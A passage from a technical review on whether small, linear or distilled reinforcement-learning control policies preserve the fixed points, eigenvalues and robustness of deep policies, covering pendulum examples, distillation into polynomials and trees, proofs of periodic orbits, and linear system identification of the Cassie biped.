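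They then made the tasks harder. Some runs began with the walker lying on the ground, the bodies were heavier or had weaker motors, and falling no longer ended the run. The linear policy learned to get up and move forward, but it walked less efficiently than the deep network. The best policy had 500 random features, each of the form

$$y_i = \sin\Big(\tfrac{1}{\nu}\textstyle\sum_j P_{ij}x_j + \phi_i\Big),$$

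with a linear policy on top. (Here $\nu$ is a scale for the observations.) The numbers $P_{ij}$ and $\phi_i$ are random and stay fixed, so training only adjusts the final layer. This policy slightly outscored the deep network. It also withstood pushes best when its training had included varied starting positions, although nobody had pushed it during training.

The objection holds for purely linear policies, which fell behind once the task required more than one kind of movement. But the harder walker still didn't need a deep network. Rajeswaran and colleagues concluded that the benchmarks were too limited to show which kind of policy is best for control.

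Even on the original tasks, a good linear policy does not show how a deep one behaves. After ten million simulated steps on the half-cheetah, the linear policies of Mania and colleagues averaged 5,024 points, while soft actor-critic, a newer algorithm for deep networks, reached about 11,500. The deep policy scored more than twice as high, so it must move differently.

Mania and colleagues proposed the linear quadratic regulator as a test problem with a known answer. The dynamics are linear, $x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t$ plus noise, and the cost is a sum of squares. If $A$ and $B$ are known, control theory gives the best policy exactly, and it is linear, $u_t = Mx_t$. Their example has three state variables and three controls, so $M$ has nine weights. Without control, the spectral radius is about 1.024, so an error takes roughly 29 steps to double. Such slow growth is easy to miss in a short trial,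 and a learning algorithm may then settle on a policy that never stabilises the system. Computing the eigenvalues of $A + BM$ would expose the mistake immediately. Random search found nearly optimal policies for this system, but it needed far more data than the classical approach of estimating $A$ and $B$ and computing the policy from them.

### Circuits of a few neurons

Other small policies come from biology. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and a small circuit among them makes it move forwards or backwards when someone taps its dish. Lechner, Hasani and Grosu (2018), in *Neuronal Circuit Policies*, kept the wiring of this circuit, which has nine classes of neuron, and used random search to adjust the strengths of the connections and the properties of the cells. The voltage $v_i$ of each neuron between the sensors and the motors follows

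$$C\,\frac{dv_i}{dt} = G\,(V_{\text{leak}} - v_i) + \sum I_{\text{in}},$$

so it leaks back towards a resting value while currents from other neurons push it up or down.

The circuit learned to balance a pole on a cart, drive an underpowered car up a hill (Mountain Car) and park a small wheeled robot. It scored about 3,716 on one version of the pole task and 91.5 on one version of Mountain Car, which Lechner and colleagues judged to be as good as deep networks. These scores include only successful training runs, which made up about a quarter of the runs on Mountain Car. The circuit did each task by itself, without a perception module, but the tasks were small. In the pole and car tasks, it received two numbers that already described the state, such as an angle and a velocity, and produced one output.

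Direct analysis explains one of the failures Lechner and colleagues reported. When the circuit received only the pole's angle and angular velocity, it kept the pole up, but the cart drifted slowly towards one end of the track. The physics doesn't depend on the cart's position, and the policy never receives it, so the position column of the Jacobian contains only zeros and, in continuous time, one eigenvalue is exactly zero. No choice of connection strengths can therefore bring the cart back to the centre. Lechner and colleagues replaced the angular velocity with the cart's position and added a reward for staying near the middle.

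They interpreted the trained circuits by plotting each neuron's activity during a run. On the pole task, four neurons acted to keep the pole from falling left and four others to keep it from falling right, much like the competition between forward and backward movement in the worm. These plots show when each neuron is active, but they don't give a stability margin.

Policies for image-based tasks need to turn pixels into useful features. Cuccu, Togelius and Cudré-Mauroux (2018), in *Playing Atari with Six Neurons*, separated this step from the choice of action. Their encoder builds a dictionary of image fragments, such as the background, the player's figure or an enemy, and represents each screen as a string of ones and zeros that records which fragments it contains. A single layer of recurrent neurons, one for each joystick action, receives this string. The layer has 6 to 18 neurons, depending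 on the game, and about 3,000 connections in the largest case. The closest comparison is a network of about 650 neurons and 436,000 connections, also trained by an evolutionary method.

The small network scored higher on four of the ten games. Its score was much higher on Qbert (1,250 points against 147.5) and slightly higher on Phoenix (4,600 against 4,041), but far lower on Kangaroo (1,200 against 11,200) and Seaquest (320 against 1,390). Cuccu and colleagues had little computing power and stopped each game after 200 actions, so longer games would probably have raised its scores. They also say that some games, including Seaquest, have dynamics that are hard for such tiny networks to learn.

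The neuron count in the title includes only the neurons that choose the action. Each dictionary fragment is an image of 70 by 80 pixels, and a typical run ended with 30 to 50 fragments, or 168,000 to 280,000 stored numbers. The encoder is simple, and Cuccu and colleagues argue that it can't be making the decisions, but the whole system is not much smaller than the network it replaced. A stability analysis would also have to include the encoder, because a small change on the screen affects the action only through the fragments it switches on or off. Both this switching and the choice of the most active neuron are discontinuous, so the derivatives in a Jacobian are either zero or undefined.

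Worm-inspired circuits have also relied on separate layers to process camera images. In 2020 a group that included Lechner, Hasani and Grosu trained a circuit of 19 neurons to keep a car in its lane. Convolutional layers, the standard kind of network for images, first reduced each camera frame to 32 features. Researchers can inspect the 19 neurons one by one, but an error in the convolutional layers could still send the car off the road.

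### How many dimensions does the space of policies have?

Many different settings of a network's weights produce the same behaviour. For example, swapping two hidden neurons along with their connections changes the list of weights but not the policy's actions. A large network may therefore have far fewer ways to behave than it has weights.

Tenedini, Zamboni and colleagues (2025), in *From Parameters to Behaviors*, tried to count them. They generated up to 100,000 networks with random weights for Mountain Car and kept the tenth whose actions were most unusual. Then they trained an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder $f$ compresses the weights $\theta$ into a short code $z$ and a decoder $g$ turns the code back into a full set of weights. Training minimised the difference in actions,

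$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\theta,s}\,\big\|\pi_\theta(s) - \pi_{g(f(\theta))}(s)\big\|^2 ,$$

so the decoder was free to produce different weights as long as the policy behaved alike.

In the most extreme case, a single number replaced a policy's 121,801 weights. On the standard task of reaching the hilltop, policies decoded from one number did as well as those in the original collection. On the task of driving fast, one number recovered 68% to 79% of the original performance for the largest networks, and three numbers recovered essentially all of it. Policies that keep the car high on the slope were rare in the collection, and even three numbers recovered only 57% to 87% of the original performance.

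Tenedini and colleagues conjecture that the number of dimensions depends on the environment and not on the size of the network. Their results partly fit this, since large networks did not need longer codes than small ones. Networks with only about ten weights compressed worst, which they attribute to unstable training. More complicated bodies needed longer codes. For front flips by the half-cheetah, a code of five numbers recovered about half the original performance, and a code of 16 numbers exceeded the original.

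These percentages compare the decoded policies with untrained random networks, most of which perform poorly, so a full recovery can still be a bad policy. A follow-up from the same group, Fraschini, Tenedini and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Behavioral Compression*, found that searching the compressed space for good hopper policies failed. They blame the training objective. Two policies can choose almost the same action in every state and still end up in very different places, because small differences accumulate over a run. The known bound on how far apart the visited states can be grows in proportion to the length of the run. (Small policies distilled from large ones face the same difficulty.)

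Fraschini and colleagues therefore trained the decoder so that its policies together visit the same states as the originals. The search then found hopper policies competitive with those of standard deep algorithms, and policies for hopping backwards that were better than any in the original collection. The number of dimensions thus depends on how we define the same behaviour. Neither definition includes stability, so two policies with nearby codes could have quite different eigenvalues.

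Nor does the decoder supply a small policy to analyse, because its output is a network of the original size. The gain would be in sensitivity analysis. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{d\lambda}{dz} = \sum_i \frac{\partial\lambda}{\partial\theta_i}\,\frac{\partial g_i}{\partial z},$$

so a handful of derivatives could describe how an eigenvalue changes across the whole family of decoded policies, instead of one for each weight.

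### Tiny networks that predict choices

The clearest phase portraits of small trained networks come from neuroscience. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, trained networks of one to four units to predict the choices of individual monkeys, rats and mice. In a typical task, the animal repeatedly chooses between two actions, one of which is rewarded more often. The better action changes from time to time without warning. Networks with one or two units have 40 to 80 parameters, compared with 2 to 10 for the usual models in psychology. They predicted the choices better than any standard model with the same number of changing variables, and about as well as larger networks.

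With a single unit, one number describes the network's state, the log odds of choosing $A_1$:

$$L(t) = \ln\frac{\Pr(A_1)}{\Pr(A_2)} .$$

The phase portrait plots the change $\Delta L = L(t+1) - L(t)$ against $L$, with a separate curve for each combination of action and outcome. Suppose the curve for a rewarded $A_1$ is the straight line $\Delta L = 0.3\,(2 - L)$. It crosses zero at $L = 2$, where the probability of choosing $A_1$ is 88%. If the animal kept choosing $A_1$ and being rewarded, its preference would settle there. The eigenvalue is 1 plus the slope of the curve, here 0.7, so each trial removes 30% of the remaining distance. The slope therefore shows how fast the animal learns, and a curved line means its learning rate depends on its current preference.

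The outcome varies from trial to trial, so the state jumps between curves and seldom reaches any of these fixed points, but the points still differ between strategies. An animal that reasons by Bayesian inference should treat a missing reward for $A_1$ as evidence for $A_2$, so the two curves should coincide. One monkey's curves did not coincide, and unrewarded trials pulled its preference towards indifference ($L = 0$), as in simple trial-and-error learning. The curves also bent in ways that none of the standard models predicted.

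With two units, the portrait becomes a plane for each outcome, with arrows showing how the next trial changes the state. For a monkey's unrewarded choices, the arrows led to the diagonal where both units are equal, meaning that the value of the unrewarded action drifted towards that of the other action instead of towards zero. To check this, Ji-An and colleagues added the drift to a standard learning model, which then predicted the choices almost as well as the two-unit network.

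These networks imitate behaviour in simple tasks. None of them has to control a system such as a pendulum, and the animal's choice hardly affects what it faces next. When one unit fits the data, a single summary of the past is enough to predict the choices in that task, but the animal's brain is not necessarily simple. Networks fitted to human participants, whose tasks offered more actions or graded rewards, needed 5 to 20 units. The method also assumes a choice from a short list, as Radmard, Bays and Lengyel (2025) point out in *Setting Up for Failure*. They trained recurrent networks to reproduce continuous responses (colours recalled from memory), which is closer to what a motor torque would require.

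Ji-An and colleagues also drew the phase portrait of an artificial agent, a recurrent network trained by reinforcement learning to earn as much as possible in one of these tasks. Earlier researchers had concluded from the agent's pattern of choices that it used an internal model of the task to update the value of each action, but its phase portrait looked much more like that of a Bayesian learner with one variable. The match was not exact. In a one-variable system, the value of $L$ and the outcome would together determine the change in $L$, but in the agent the same value and outcome could lead to several different changes, which lay on parallel curves. The agent's memory of earlier trials must therefore affect its choices in ways that $L$ does not capture.

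## Does a small copy of a large policy keep its stability?

A small policy trained from scratch is only weak evidence about a particular deep network. Distillation instead fits a small model to that network's actions. An engineer could analyse this copy by hand and apply the results to the original if the two had the same fixed points and eigenvalues. Matching the actions doesn't guarantee this, because stability also depends on how the actions change with the state.

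### How distillation works

The trained network is called the teacher and the copy the student. The student can be a polynomial, a formula, a decision tree or a small network.

The first step is to collect states $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and record the teacher's action in each. A network without memory gives an action for any state at all, as Zolman, Lagemann and colleagues (2025), in *SINDy-RL for interpretable and efficient model-based reinforcement learning*, point out, so the states don't have to come from the teacher's own runs. The second step is a regression, which chooses the student $\hat\pi$ with the smallest average error,

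$$\mathcal{L}(\hat\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\|\hat\pi(x_i) - \pi(x_i)\big\|^2 .$$

Some researchers add a third step, fine-tuning, which adjusts the student's parameters to raise its return on the task. Fine-tuning often makes the student perform much better, but it also makes the student act less like the teacher wherever a different action gives a higher return.

In behaviour cloning, the training states all come from the teacher's runs, so the student learns what to do only in the states the teacher visits. Its small errors then carry it into states it has never seen, where its errors are larger. DAgger (dataset aggregation) lets the student act, records the states it reaches, looks up the teacher's action in each, adds these pairs to the dataset, and fits the student again.

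*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on about 40,000 students, including linear policies, trees and small networks. DAgger beat behaviour cloning on classic control tasks, such as the pendulum, and on simulated robots. The students almost always matched their teachers' returns on the classic tasks, but on the robots and on Atari games even the best method produced students that fell short on average. Small networks did best on the classic tasks, and trees did best on the Atari games, where the students received the positions of objects instead of pixels.

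Small copies therefore often closely match the large policy's return on small tasks, but do so less often on large ones. Kohler and colleagues did not compare fixed points or eigenvalues.

### Polynomial copies

Zolman and colleagues fitted a cubic polynomial to their pendulum-on-a-cart network. The polynomial has at most 55 coefficients, far fewer than the network has weights. Their method favours sparse polynomials, in which most coefficients are zero, but the fitted policies were not sparse. Even with all 55 terms, an engineer can write down the policy's derivatives directly.

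They tried six ways of choosing the states, including a regular grid, recorded data and new trajectories simulated with their fitted model of the environment. The simulated trajectories worked well, and adding a little random noise to the states did not make the copy worse. In the main test, the copy's median return was within about 1% of the original network's.

To see where a copy is unreliable, they fitted 20 polynomials to different random subsets of the data and measured how much the polynomials disagreed. For the rotating cylinder, the copy achieved less than half of the network's drag reduction, and the disagreement suggested why. The network drives the flow into a limit cycle, and most of the data came from inside that cycle. When the copy controlled the real simulation, the flow drifted into regions where the 20 polynomials disagreed strongly, and the copy then had difficulty bringing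 it to the cycle.

In another experiment, they kept training a cart policy until its performance got worse and it became unstable near the upright position. The polynomial they fitted to this network was stable there, and its median return was about 20% higher than the network's. The polynomial could therefore be useful as a replacement controller, but an engineer who used its eigenvalues to check the network would wrongly conclude that the network was stable.

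### Why matching actions is not enough

The one-neuron pendulum policy shows how a copy and an original can differ in this way. Add a small ripple to its torque:

$$u = -2\tanh\!\big(3\theta + \tfrac{2}{3}\omega\big) + 0.05\sin(60\,\theta).$$

The two policies never differ by more than 0.05, which is 2.5% of the motor's limit. But the ripple is steep. Its slope at $\theta = 0$ is $0.05 \times 60 = 3$, so the slope of the torque with respect to the angle changes from −6 to −3. The equation for the eigenvalues becomes

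$$\lambda^2 + 4\lambda - 6 = 0,$$

with solutions of about $+1.16$ and $-5.16$. Without the ripple they were −1 and −3. The upright position is now unstable, and a small tilt doubles about every 0.6 seconds.

The return barely changes, because the pendulum leaves the top but settles only about 2.2 degrees to one side, where it loses roughly 0.3 points in a 200-step episode. This agrees with a theorem in *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which under certain conditions bounds a student's return by the student's distance from the optimal policy on the states that the optimal policy visits. A small action error can guarantee a small loss of return without determining the type of fixed point.

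A ripple $a\sin(n\theta)$ changes the action by at most $a$, but it changes the slope at the top by $an$ and makes the pendulum unstable there whenever $an > 1$. However small the permitted error in the actions, a ripple within that limit can therefore make the pendulum unstable if $n$ is large enough.

Matching the slopes is not enough either. If a copy has exactly the right slopes but its torque is too high by 0.05 everywhere, the resting position moves by about 3 degrees. If the offset exceeds about 0.097, just under 5% of the motor's limit, there is no resting position near the top.

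A large network can oscillate as fast as this ripple, but a cubic polynomial cannot. In practice, the greater danger may be that a simple copy smooths out a ripple the network has, rather than inventing one. This might have happened with the overtrained cart policy, although Zolman and colleagues did not compare slopes.

### When a copy can be trusted

Suppose that no eigenvalue at a fixed point of the original closed loop lies exactly on the boundary between stable and unstable. If the copy's actions and their first derivatives are close enough to the original's near that point, then by a standard result in dynamical systems theory, the copy's closed loop has exactly one fixed point nearby, with the same numbers of stable and unstable directions as the original.

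How closely the copy must match the large policy depends on the system. In the pendulum example, the large policy's slope with respect to angle is −6, and the slope must stay below −5 for the upright position to be stable. If the copy outputs the right action at that position, its slope can be too shallow by anything less than a sixth. Where the closed loop's Jacobian is strongly non-normal, a much smaller error can change whether the system is stable.

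If both policies are smooth, an error bound on the actions does limit the error in the slopes. Let $e(\theta)$ be the difference between copy and original at zero velocity. If $|e| \le \varepsilon$ and the second derivative satisfies $|e''| \le M$ over a wide enough range of angles, a classical inequality gives

$$|e'| \le \sqrt{2\varepsilon M}.$$

The second derivative of the original pendulum policy never exceeds about 14. If the copy's second derivative is no larger, $M$ is at most 28, and a torque error below 0.018 (0.9% of the limit) keeps the slope error below 1. This bound does not cover the ripple, because the ripple's second derivative reaches 180. Networks built from rectified linear units, a common choice, have kinks where the second derivative does not exist, so the inequality doesn't apply to them directly.

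One can also put the slopes into the fit. Pfrommer, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *TaSIL*, add a penalty for differences between the derivatives of the two policies. With first derivatives only, the student minimises the average over the sampled states of

$$\big\|\hat\pi(x) - \pi(x)\big\| + \Big\|\frac{\partial\hat\pi}{\partial x}(x) - \frac{\partial\pi}{\partial x}(x)\Big\| .$$

A single sample at the top of the pendulum would then reveal the ripple, because the two slopes there are −3 and −6. Pfrommer and colleagues proved that if this kind of loss is small on the teacher's trajectories, the error stays small on the student's own trajectories, provided the teacher is robust in a specific sense. *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) builds on their method and states the assumption that, when small disturbances act on the teacher's closed loop, two trajectories from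 different starting points still approach each other, up to a gap that depends on the size of the disturbances. The student therefore inherits good behaviour only if the teacher already has a safety margin. In tests on simulated robots, the extra penalty improved on behaviour cloning and DAgger.

The guarantee also requires smooth policies. *Improved Sample Complexity of Imitation Learning for Barrier Model Predictive Control* (2024) warns that if a teacher switches between several smooth pieces and the student misses a switch, the closed loop could become unstable. The cylinder policy is close to this case because it reverses abruptly.

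Without such conditions, the errors can grow extremely fast. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) studies students that learn only from recordings of the teacher and do not know the physics. It constructs families of tasks in which everything is smooth and the system is stable with or without the teacher. Even so, any smooth deterministic student has an error that grows exponentially with the length of the run, relative to its error on the recordings. The construction uses two systems, each with its own teacher. The recordings don't show which system the student faces, and a policy that imitates the teacher well enough makes one of them unstable. In a simulation of such a system, a student trained by ordinary regression did worse in the long run than random actions or no action, because those left the system's natural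 stability intact.

An engineer who distils a network is usually in a better position, because they can query the network for its action in any state. Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that ordinary behaviour cloning works if the teacher is smooth and stabilises the system, and if the recorded trajectories are spread widely enough around the states that matter. This holds even for systems that are unstable without control, such as an upright pendulum. The result gives a theoretical reason for adding noise to the sampled states, as Zolman and colleagues did.

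### Trees

Decision trees are popular students because people can read them as nested if-then rules. But an ordinary tree gives one constant action for each region of the state space, so its slope is zero inside every region and undefined at the borders. If a resting position near the top of the pendulum lies inside a region, the tree adds nothing to the Jacobian there, and the eigenvalues are those of the uncontrolled pendulum, about ±3.87. A tree of this kind therefore can't reproduce the teacher's eigenvalues at the top, however closely it matches the teacher's actions.

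A tree can still keep the pendulum up by switching back and forth. Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, a student project, distilled a network with two layers of 256 neurons into a tree at most seven levels deep. The task was to balance a pole on a cart. In all 50 test runs the tree lasted the full 1,000 steps, and the teacher also scored the maximum in every test. But where the teacher held the pole nearly still, the tree made it swing between two angles while the force changed direction rapidly. A fixed point had become a limit cycle, and the score did not register it. On a real machine the constant switching would cause wear. (They give the width of the swing as about ±0.5 radians, which contradicts their own failure limit of 0.209, so the true amplitude is unclear.)

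Researchers who simplify trees further also tend to monitor reward. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) removes branches from distilled trees in steps and records the reward at each step. This shows how much each simplification reduces reward, but not whether a new cycle has appeared.

*Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies* (Mern, Krishnan and colleagues, 2022) uses trees for a different purpose, to forecast what a policy will do next from its current state. The method simulates the original policy many times from that state and groups the runs by the actions taken. Each node of the resulting tree is an action, with an estimate of how likely the policy is to reach it. The forecast can help a person decide whether to approve a plan, but it does not describe how the policy reacts to a disturbance that the simulations left out.

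### A direct test on the pendulum

Conditions on slopes apply only near a fixed point, so a copy can agree with the original when the pendulum is upright and still fail elsewhere. Cyranka and colleagues tested for such failures by comparing deep policies, small distilled networks and short formulas on two tasks.

The pendulum experiment began with a trained deep network and states sampled from the experience stored during its training. An evolutionary search then looked for formulas that matched the network's actions, using only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. A network with a single layer of 10 neurons was also fitted. Regression alone produced a formula that performed far worse than the deep network, with an average return of −1,061 against −149. Fine-tuning the formula on the return raised this to −165 with one optimisation method and −207 with another. The fine-tuned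 formula was therefore partly a new policy rather than just a copy of the network.

They then switched the simulator from the semi-implicit Euler method, which updates the angle with the new velocity, to the explicit Euler method, which uses the old velocity. Both methods approximate the same physics and become exact as the time step shrinks, so a policy that has really solved the task should work with either.

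The methods differ noticeably at the usual step of 0.05 seconds. For small swings around the bottom without a motor, the explicit method multiplies the amplitude by $\sqrt{1 + 15h^2}$ at each step of length $h$, so the swing grows by about 45% per second. This acts like slight negative friction, which a robust policy should be able to compensate for.

| Policy | Semi-implicit, 0.05 s (training) | Explicit, 0.05 s | Semi-implicit, 0.025 s | Explicit, 0.025 s |
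|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep network | −149 | −138 | −298 | −278 |
| 10-neuron network | −157 | −304 | −311 | −290 |
| Formula, first method | −165 | −659 | −331 | −1,020 |
| Formula, second method | −207 | −604 | −431 | −910 |
| Earlier published formula | −150 | −703 | −318 | −994 |

Each number is an average over 100 runs. Halving the time step doubles even the deep network's losses, probably because the same stretch of time contains twice as many steps, so the policies should be compared within a column.

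In the training simulator, the deep network, the 10-neuron network and two of the formulas perform almost identically. Under the explicit method with the original step, the formulas lose about four to five times as much as the deep network, and the 10-neuron network loses about twice as much. The deep network does slightly better than in the training simulator, perhaps because the added energy helps it swing the pendulum up. With the shorter step, the 10-neuron network nearly matches the deep one under both methods, so it does not clearly share the formulas' weakness.

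### Orbits that never end

The averages fell because some runs never reached the top. The formulas' structure suggests an explanation. In all three, the velocity term is multiplied or divided by $\cos\theta$, which changes sign when the pendulum is horizontal. The motor therefore tends to push with the motion in the lower half of the circle and against it in the upper half. This is a sensible way to swing up and then brake, but a pendulum that keeps going round gains energy in the lower half and loses it in the upper half. If the gain and loss are equal over a full turn, the rotation never stops. A little extra energy from the simulator could be enough to keep it going.

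Cyranka and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm to search for the worst starting states. In the training simulator, over 1,000 steps, the worst score they report for their own formulas was −9,870. The worst scores for the other policies were −874 for the earlier published formula, −927 for the 10-neuron network and −426 for the deep network. They found no stable periodic orbit for the deep network on the pendulum, but its worst score was still almost three times as far below zero as its average score.

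A simulation that appears to go round forever might eventually stop, or might only look periodic because of rounding errors. They therefore proved that the orbits exist. An orbit that repeats after a number of steps is a list of states in which each follows from the one before and the first follows from the last. Putting all these conditions into one function $G$ turns the orbit into a solution of $G(X) = 0$. The search supplies an approximate solution $\bar X$, and $A$ is an approximate inverse of the derivative $DG(\bar X)$. The proof needs three bounds,

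$$\|A\,G(\bar X)\| \le Y, \qquad \|I - A\,DG(\bar X)\| \le Z_0, \qquad \|A\,(DG(X) - DG(\bar X))\| \le Z_2,$$

where the third must hold for every $X$ within a distance $r^*$ of $\bar X$. Write $Z$ for the sum of $Z_0$ and $Z_2$. When $Z$ is below 1 and $r^*$ is at least $Y/(1 - Z)$, exactly one true solution lies within $r^*$ of the approximate one.

For example, suppose $G(x) = x^2 - 2$, the approximate solution is 1.414, and $r^* = 0.01$. Then $Y \approx 0.000214$, $Z_0 \approx 0$ and $Z_2 \approx 0.007$, so a true solution, $\sqrt 2$, lies within 0.00022 of 1.414.

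The computer evaluates the bounds in interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a small interval guaranteed to contain the true value despite rounding errors, so the conclusion is a theorem about the simulated pendulum.

The orbits could still be artefacts of the simulator. *The Evolution of Computer-Assisted Proof In Analysis* (2026) describes a system whose long-run behaviour changes altogether when continuous time is replaced by discrete steps. This explanation is unlikely for the earlier published formula, because Cyranka and colleagues proved periodic orbits under both methods at four step sizes from 0.01 to 0.001 seconds. The formula with an average of −207 has a periodic orbit even in the simulator used to tune it. For the formula with an average of −165, they proved orbits only under the explicit method, at steps of 0.05 and 0.0125 seconds, so the simulator may be partly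 responsible there.

A practical weakness of interval arithmetic is that the intervals widen with every operation, so they widen quickly when a wide network runs for many steps. The problem is smaller in proofs of periodic orbits, because $G$ treats all the steps at once instead of feeding each interval into the next. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) uses this approach to prove that a loop with 896 variables, built from a full language model, has an attracting orbit that repeats every eight steps.

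### The pendulum on a cart

The second task was to swing up a pole on a cart, and this time the training simulator used the explicit method. Out of a maximum score of 500, the deep network averaged 383, a 25-neuron network 333 and a longer formula 334. Under the semi-implicit method, the deep network averaged 381, while the small network fell to 273 and the formula to 220.

For the worst cases, Cyranka and colleagues subtracted points for speed and let each run continue for 2,000 steps, even if the cart left its track.

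| Policy | Explicit, 0.01 s (training) | Semi-implicit, 0.01 s | Explicit, 0.005 s | Semi-implicit, 0.005 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep network | 227 | 307 | −1,182 | −396,075 |
| 25-neuron network | −521 | −2,684,697 | −2,344 | −798,442 |
| Formula | −29,878 | −41,447 | −8,694 | −11,204 |

The largest losses come from carts that keep speeding up. At the original time step, none of the deep network's reported runs fail this way. At half that step some do, and under the semi-implicit method its worst run is far worse than the formula's. The formula fails moderately in all four settings, while the two networks fail catastrophically in some of them. A search can miss worse runs, so the true worst cases could rank differently.

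The deep network also has periodic orbits on this task under both methods. Cyranka and colleagues believe they were the first to prove that such orbits exist for a deep controller. In these mild orbits, the pole stays close to upright but keeps wobbling instead of coming to rest.

### Does simplicity cause the failures?

Cyranka and colleagues conclude that robustness increases with the number of parameters. Their averages support this, but the evidence is limited to a handful of policies on two tasks, one with two state variables and the other with four.

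Fine-tuning is another possible cause. The formulas went through a final round of optimisation for average return in a single simulator, and a policy with few parameters may reach a high score there by relying on that simulator's errors. Before fine-tuning, the pendulum formula performed too badly to serve as a comparison. One could separate the two explanations by distilling the same network into students of several sizes and fine-tuning each both in one simulator and in several. If the small students stayed fragile after tuning in several simulators, size would be the more likely cause.

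Evidence from simulated walking robots suggests that a small policy's stability depends on the objective it was designed for. *ControlHarbor* (2026) tested controllers designed by AI coding agents under disturbances such as weaker motors or a push. On the hopper and the walker, linear policies tuned to match the speed of deep ones fell under almost every disturbance. On the humanoid, a SIMBICON controller, which is a compact hand-designed type of walking controller, also fell under weaker motors and under the push when speed was the only goal. When the task demanded both speed and robustness, a SIMBICON controller matched the deep policy's return and stayed upright and moving in more than 94% of runs under every disturbance.

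On the hopper, the controllers the agents designed passed the robustness test in six of nine sessions, while a deep policy trained with varied physics failed it even after two million steps. This shows that a small policy can be robust on a body much more complicated than a pendulum, if its designer optimises partly for robustness. But these controllers were not copies of deep networks, so the result doesn't settle how distilled policies behave.

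## Can a large policy's behaviour be summarised by a linear model?

Instead of distilling a large network, an engineer can fit a linear model to recordings of it at work. A single matrix then describes the system everywhere, and its eigenvalues are easy to compute. The model may fit poorly, because both the networks and the bodies they control are strongly nonlinear. Researchers have fitted linear models to a robot's response to commands, the states an agent passes through, and the sequence of actions it chooses, and the eigenvalues mean something different in each case.

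### A walking robot that follows commands

Cassie is a life-size two-legged robot with 20 degrees of freedom and 10 motors. A deep policy with two layers of 512 units sets the motors' target positions, and an operator gives it four commands: forward speed, sideways speed, body height and turning rate. In *Bridging Model-based Safety and Model-free Reinforcement Learning through System Identification*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2022) treated the robot and its policy as one box with four inputs and four measured outputs, an approach engineers call system identification.

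They worked in simulation, because random commands would be unsafe on the real robot, and they used a different simulator from the one in which the policy had trained. They varied one command at a time, with 200 seconds of random steps, 200 seconds of random ramps and 100 seconds of a sine wave whose frequency rose from 0 to 1 Hz. Then they searched for the simplest linear differential equation that linked the command $u$ to the measured output $y$. For forward speed they found

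$$\dddot{y} + 6.432\,\ddot{y} + 11.03\,\dot{y} + 8.274\,y = 0.4694\,\ddot{u} + 6.089\,\dot{u} + 8.697\,u .$$

Engineers usually write such an equation as a transfer function, a ratio of two polynomials in which $s$ stands for differentiation. To three significant figures, the four models are

$$G_{\text{forward}} = \frac{0.469s^2 + 6.09s + 8.70}{s^3 + 6.43s^2 + 11.0s + 8.27}, \qquad G_{\text{sideways}} = \frac{13.6s + 24.6}{s^3 + 11.5s^2 + 32.5s + 40.1},$$

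$$G_{\text{height}} = \frac{146s + 37.6}{s^3 + 46.4s^2 + 161s + 38.4}, \qquad G_{\text{turning}} = \frac{0.308s^2 + 5.27s + 5.55}{s^3 + 4.60s^2 + 7.53s + 6.05}.$$

Each model has three state variables. The roots of the denominator, called poles, are the model's eigenvalues. Setting $s = 0$ gives the output the model settles at for a constant command of 1.

| Output | Fit | Fit after filtering | Eigenvalues | Settles at |
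|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward speed | 79.7% | – | −4.3, −1.05 ± 0.90i | 1.05 |
| Sideways speed | 55.9% | 83.0% | −8.1, −1.7 ± 1.4i | 0.61 |
| Height | 85.7% | – | −42.7, −3.5, −0.26 | 0.98 |
| Turning rate | 65.6% | 81.8% | −2.6, −1.0 ± 1.2i | 0.92 |

The fit is 100% minus the typical prediction error as a percentage of the output's standard deviation. A fit of 80% therefore leaves about 4% of the variance unexplained. Sideways speed and turning rate reach 80% only after a filter removes the measurements' fast oscillations, which the linear models do not describe.

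All the eigenvalues have negative real parts, although the fitting procedure did not require stability. In the forward model, the slowest-decaying disturbances shrink by a factor of about 2.9 each second. This is a simple summary of a complicated robot run by a network with hundreds of thousands of weights.

The fits are less impressive as forecasts because each prediction reached only five samples ahead, or 2.5 milliseconds at 2,000 samples per second. A robot's speed hardly changes in that time, so a good score does not guarantee a good forecast over several seconds.

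A stable model may also settle at the wrong value. The sideways model reaches only 61% of the speed the operator asks for. Some of a stable model's eigenvalues may also have little to do with the robot's behaviour. The height model's response to a command depends on the eigenvalue −3.5, which closes half the gap in 0.2 seconds. Its slowest eigenvalue, −0.26, would take 2.7 seconds to do the same, but the numerator has a root at almost the same value, which cancels the effect. Li and colleagues kept the cancelling pair because removing it made the fit worse.

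These results come from a policy with an additional convolutional network that processes the last two seconds of motion. The policy without this network also gave stable models, but its models for forward and sideways speed had numerator roots with positive real parts. A system with such roots can initially move the wrong way, for example slowing down when told to speed up, and this cannot be detected from the eigenvalues alone.

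### Where the linear description ends

The fit got worse once the sine wave's frequency passed about 0.6 Hz. Cassie steps with each foot 1.25 times per second, and Li and colleagues suspect that the policy cannot change the robot's speed faster than the robot completes a full step. This agrees with the sampling theorem, under which a system that corrects itself 1.25 times per second can follow signals only up to half that frequency, 0.625 Hz. The height model showed no obvious limit of this kind, and the robot can bend its legs at any point in the stride.

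Next they varied two commands at once but still predicted each output from its own command alone. If the four motions are independent, the fits should stay about the same. The numbers in brackets cover only frequencies below 0.6 Hz.

| Output | Own command only | Forward varies too | Sideways varies too | Height varies too | Turning varies too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward speed | 83% | – | 79% | 66% | 58% (68%) |
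| Sideways speed | 80% | 46% (69%) | – | 81% | 78% |
| Height | 83% | 48% (54%) | 81% | – | 80% |
| Turning rate | 84% | 54% (62%) | 79% | 75% | – |

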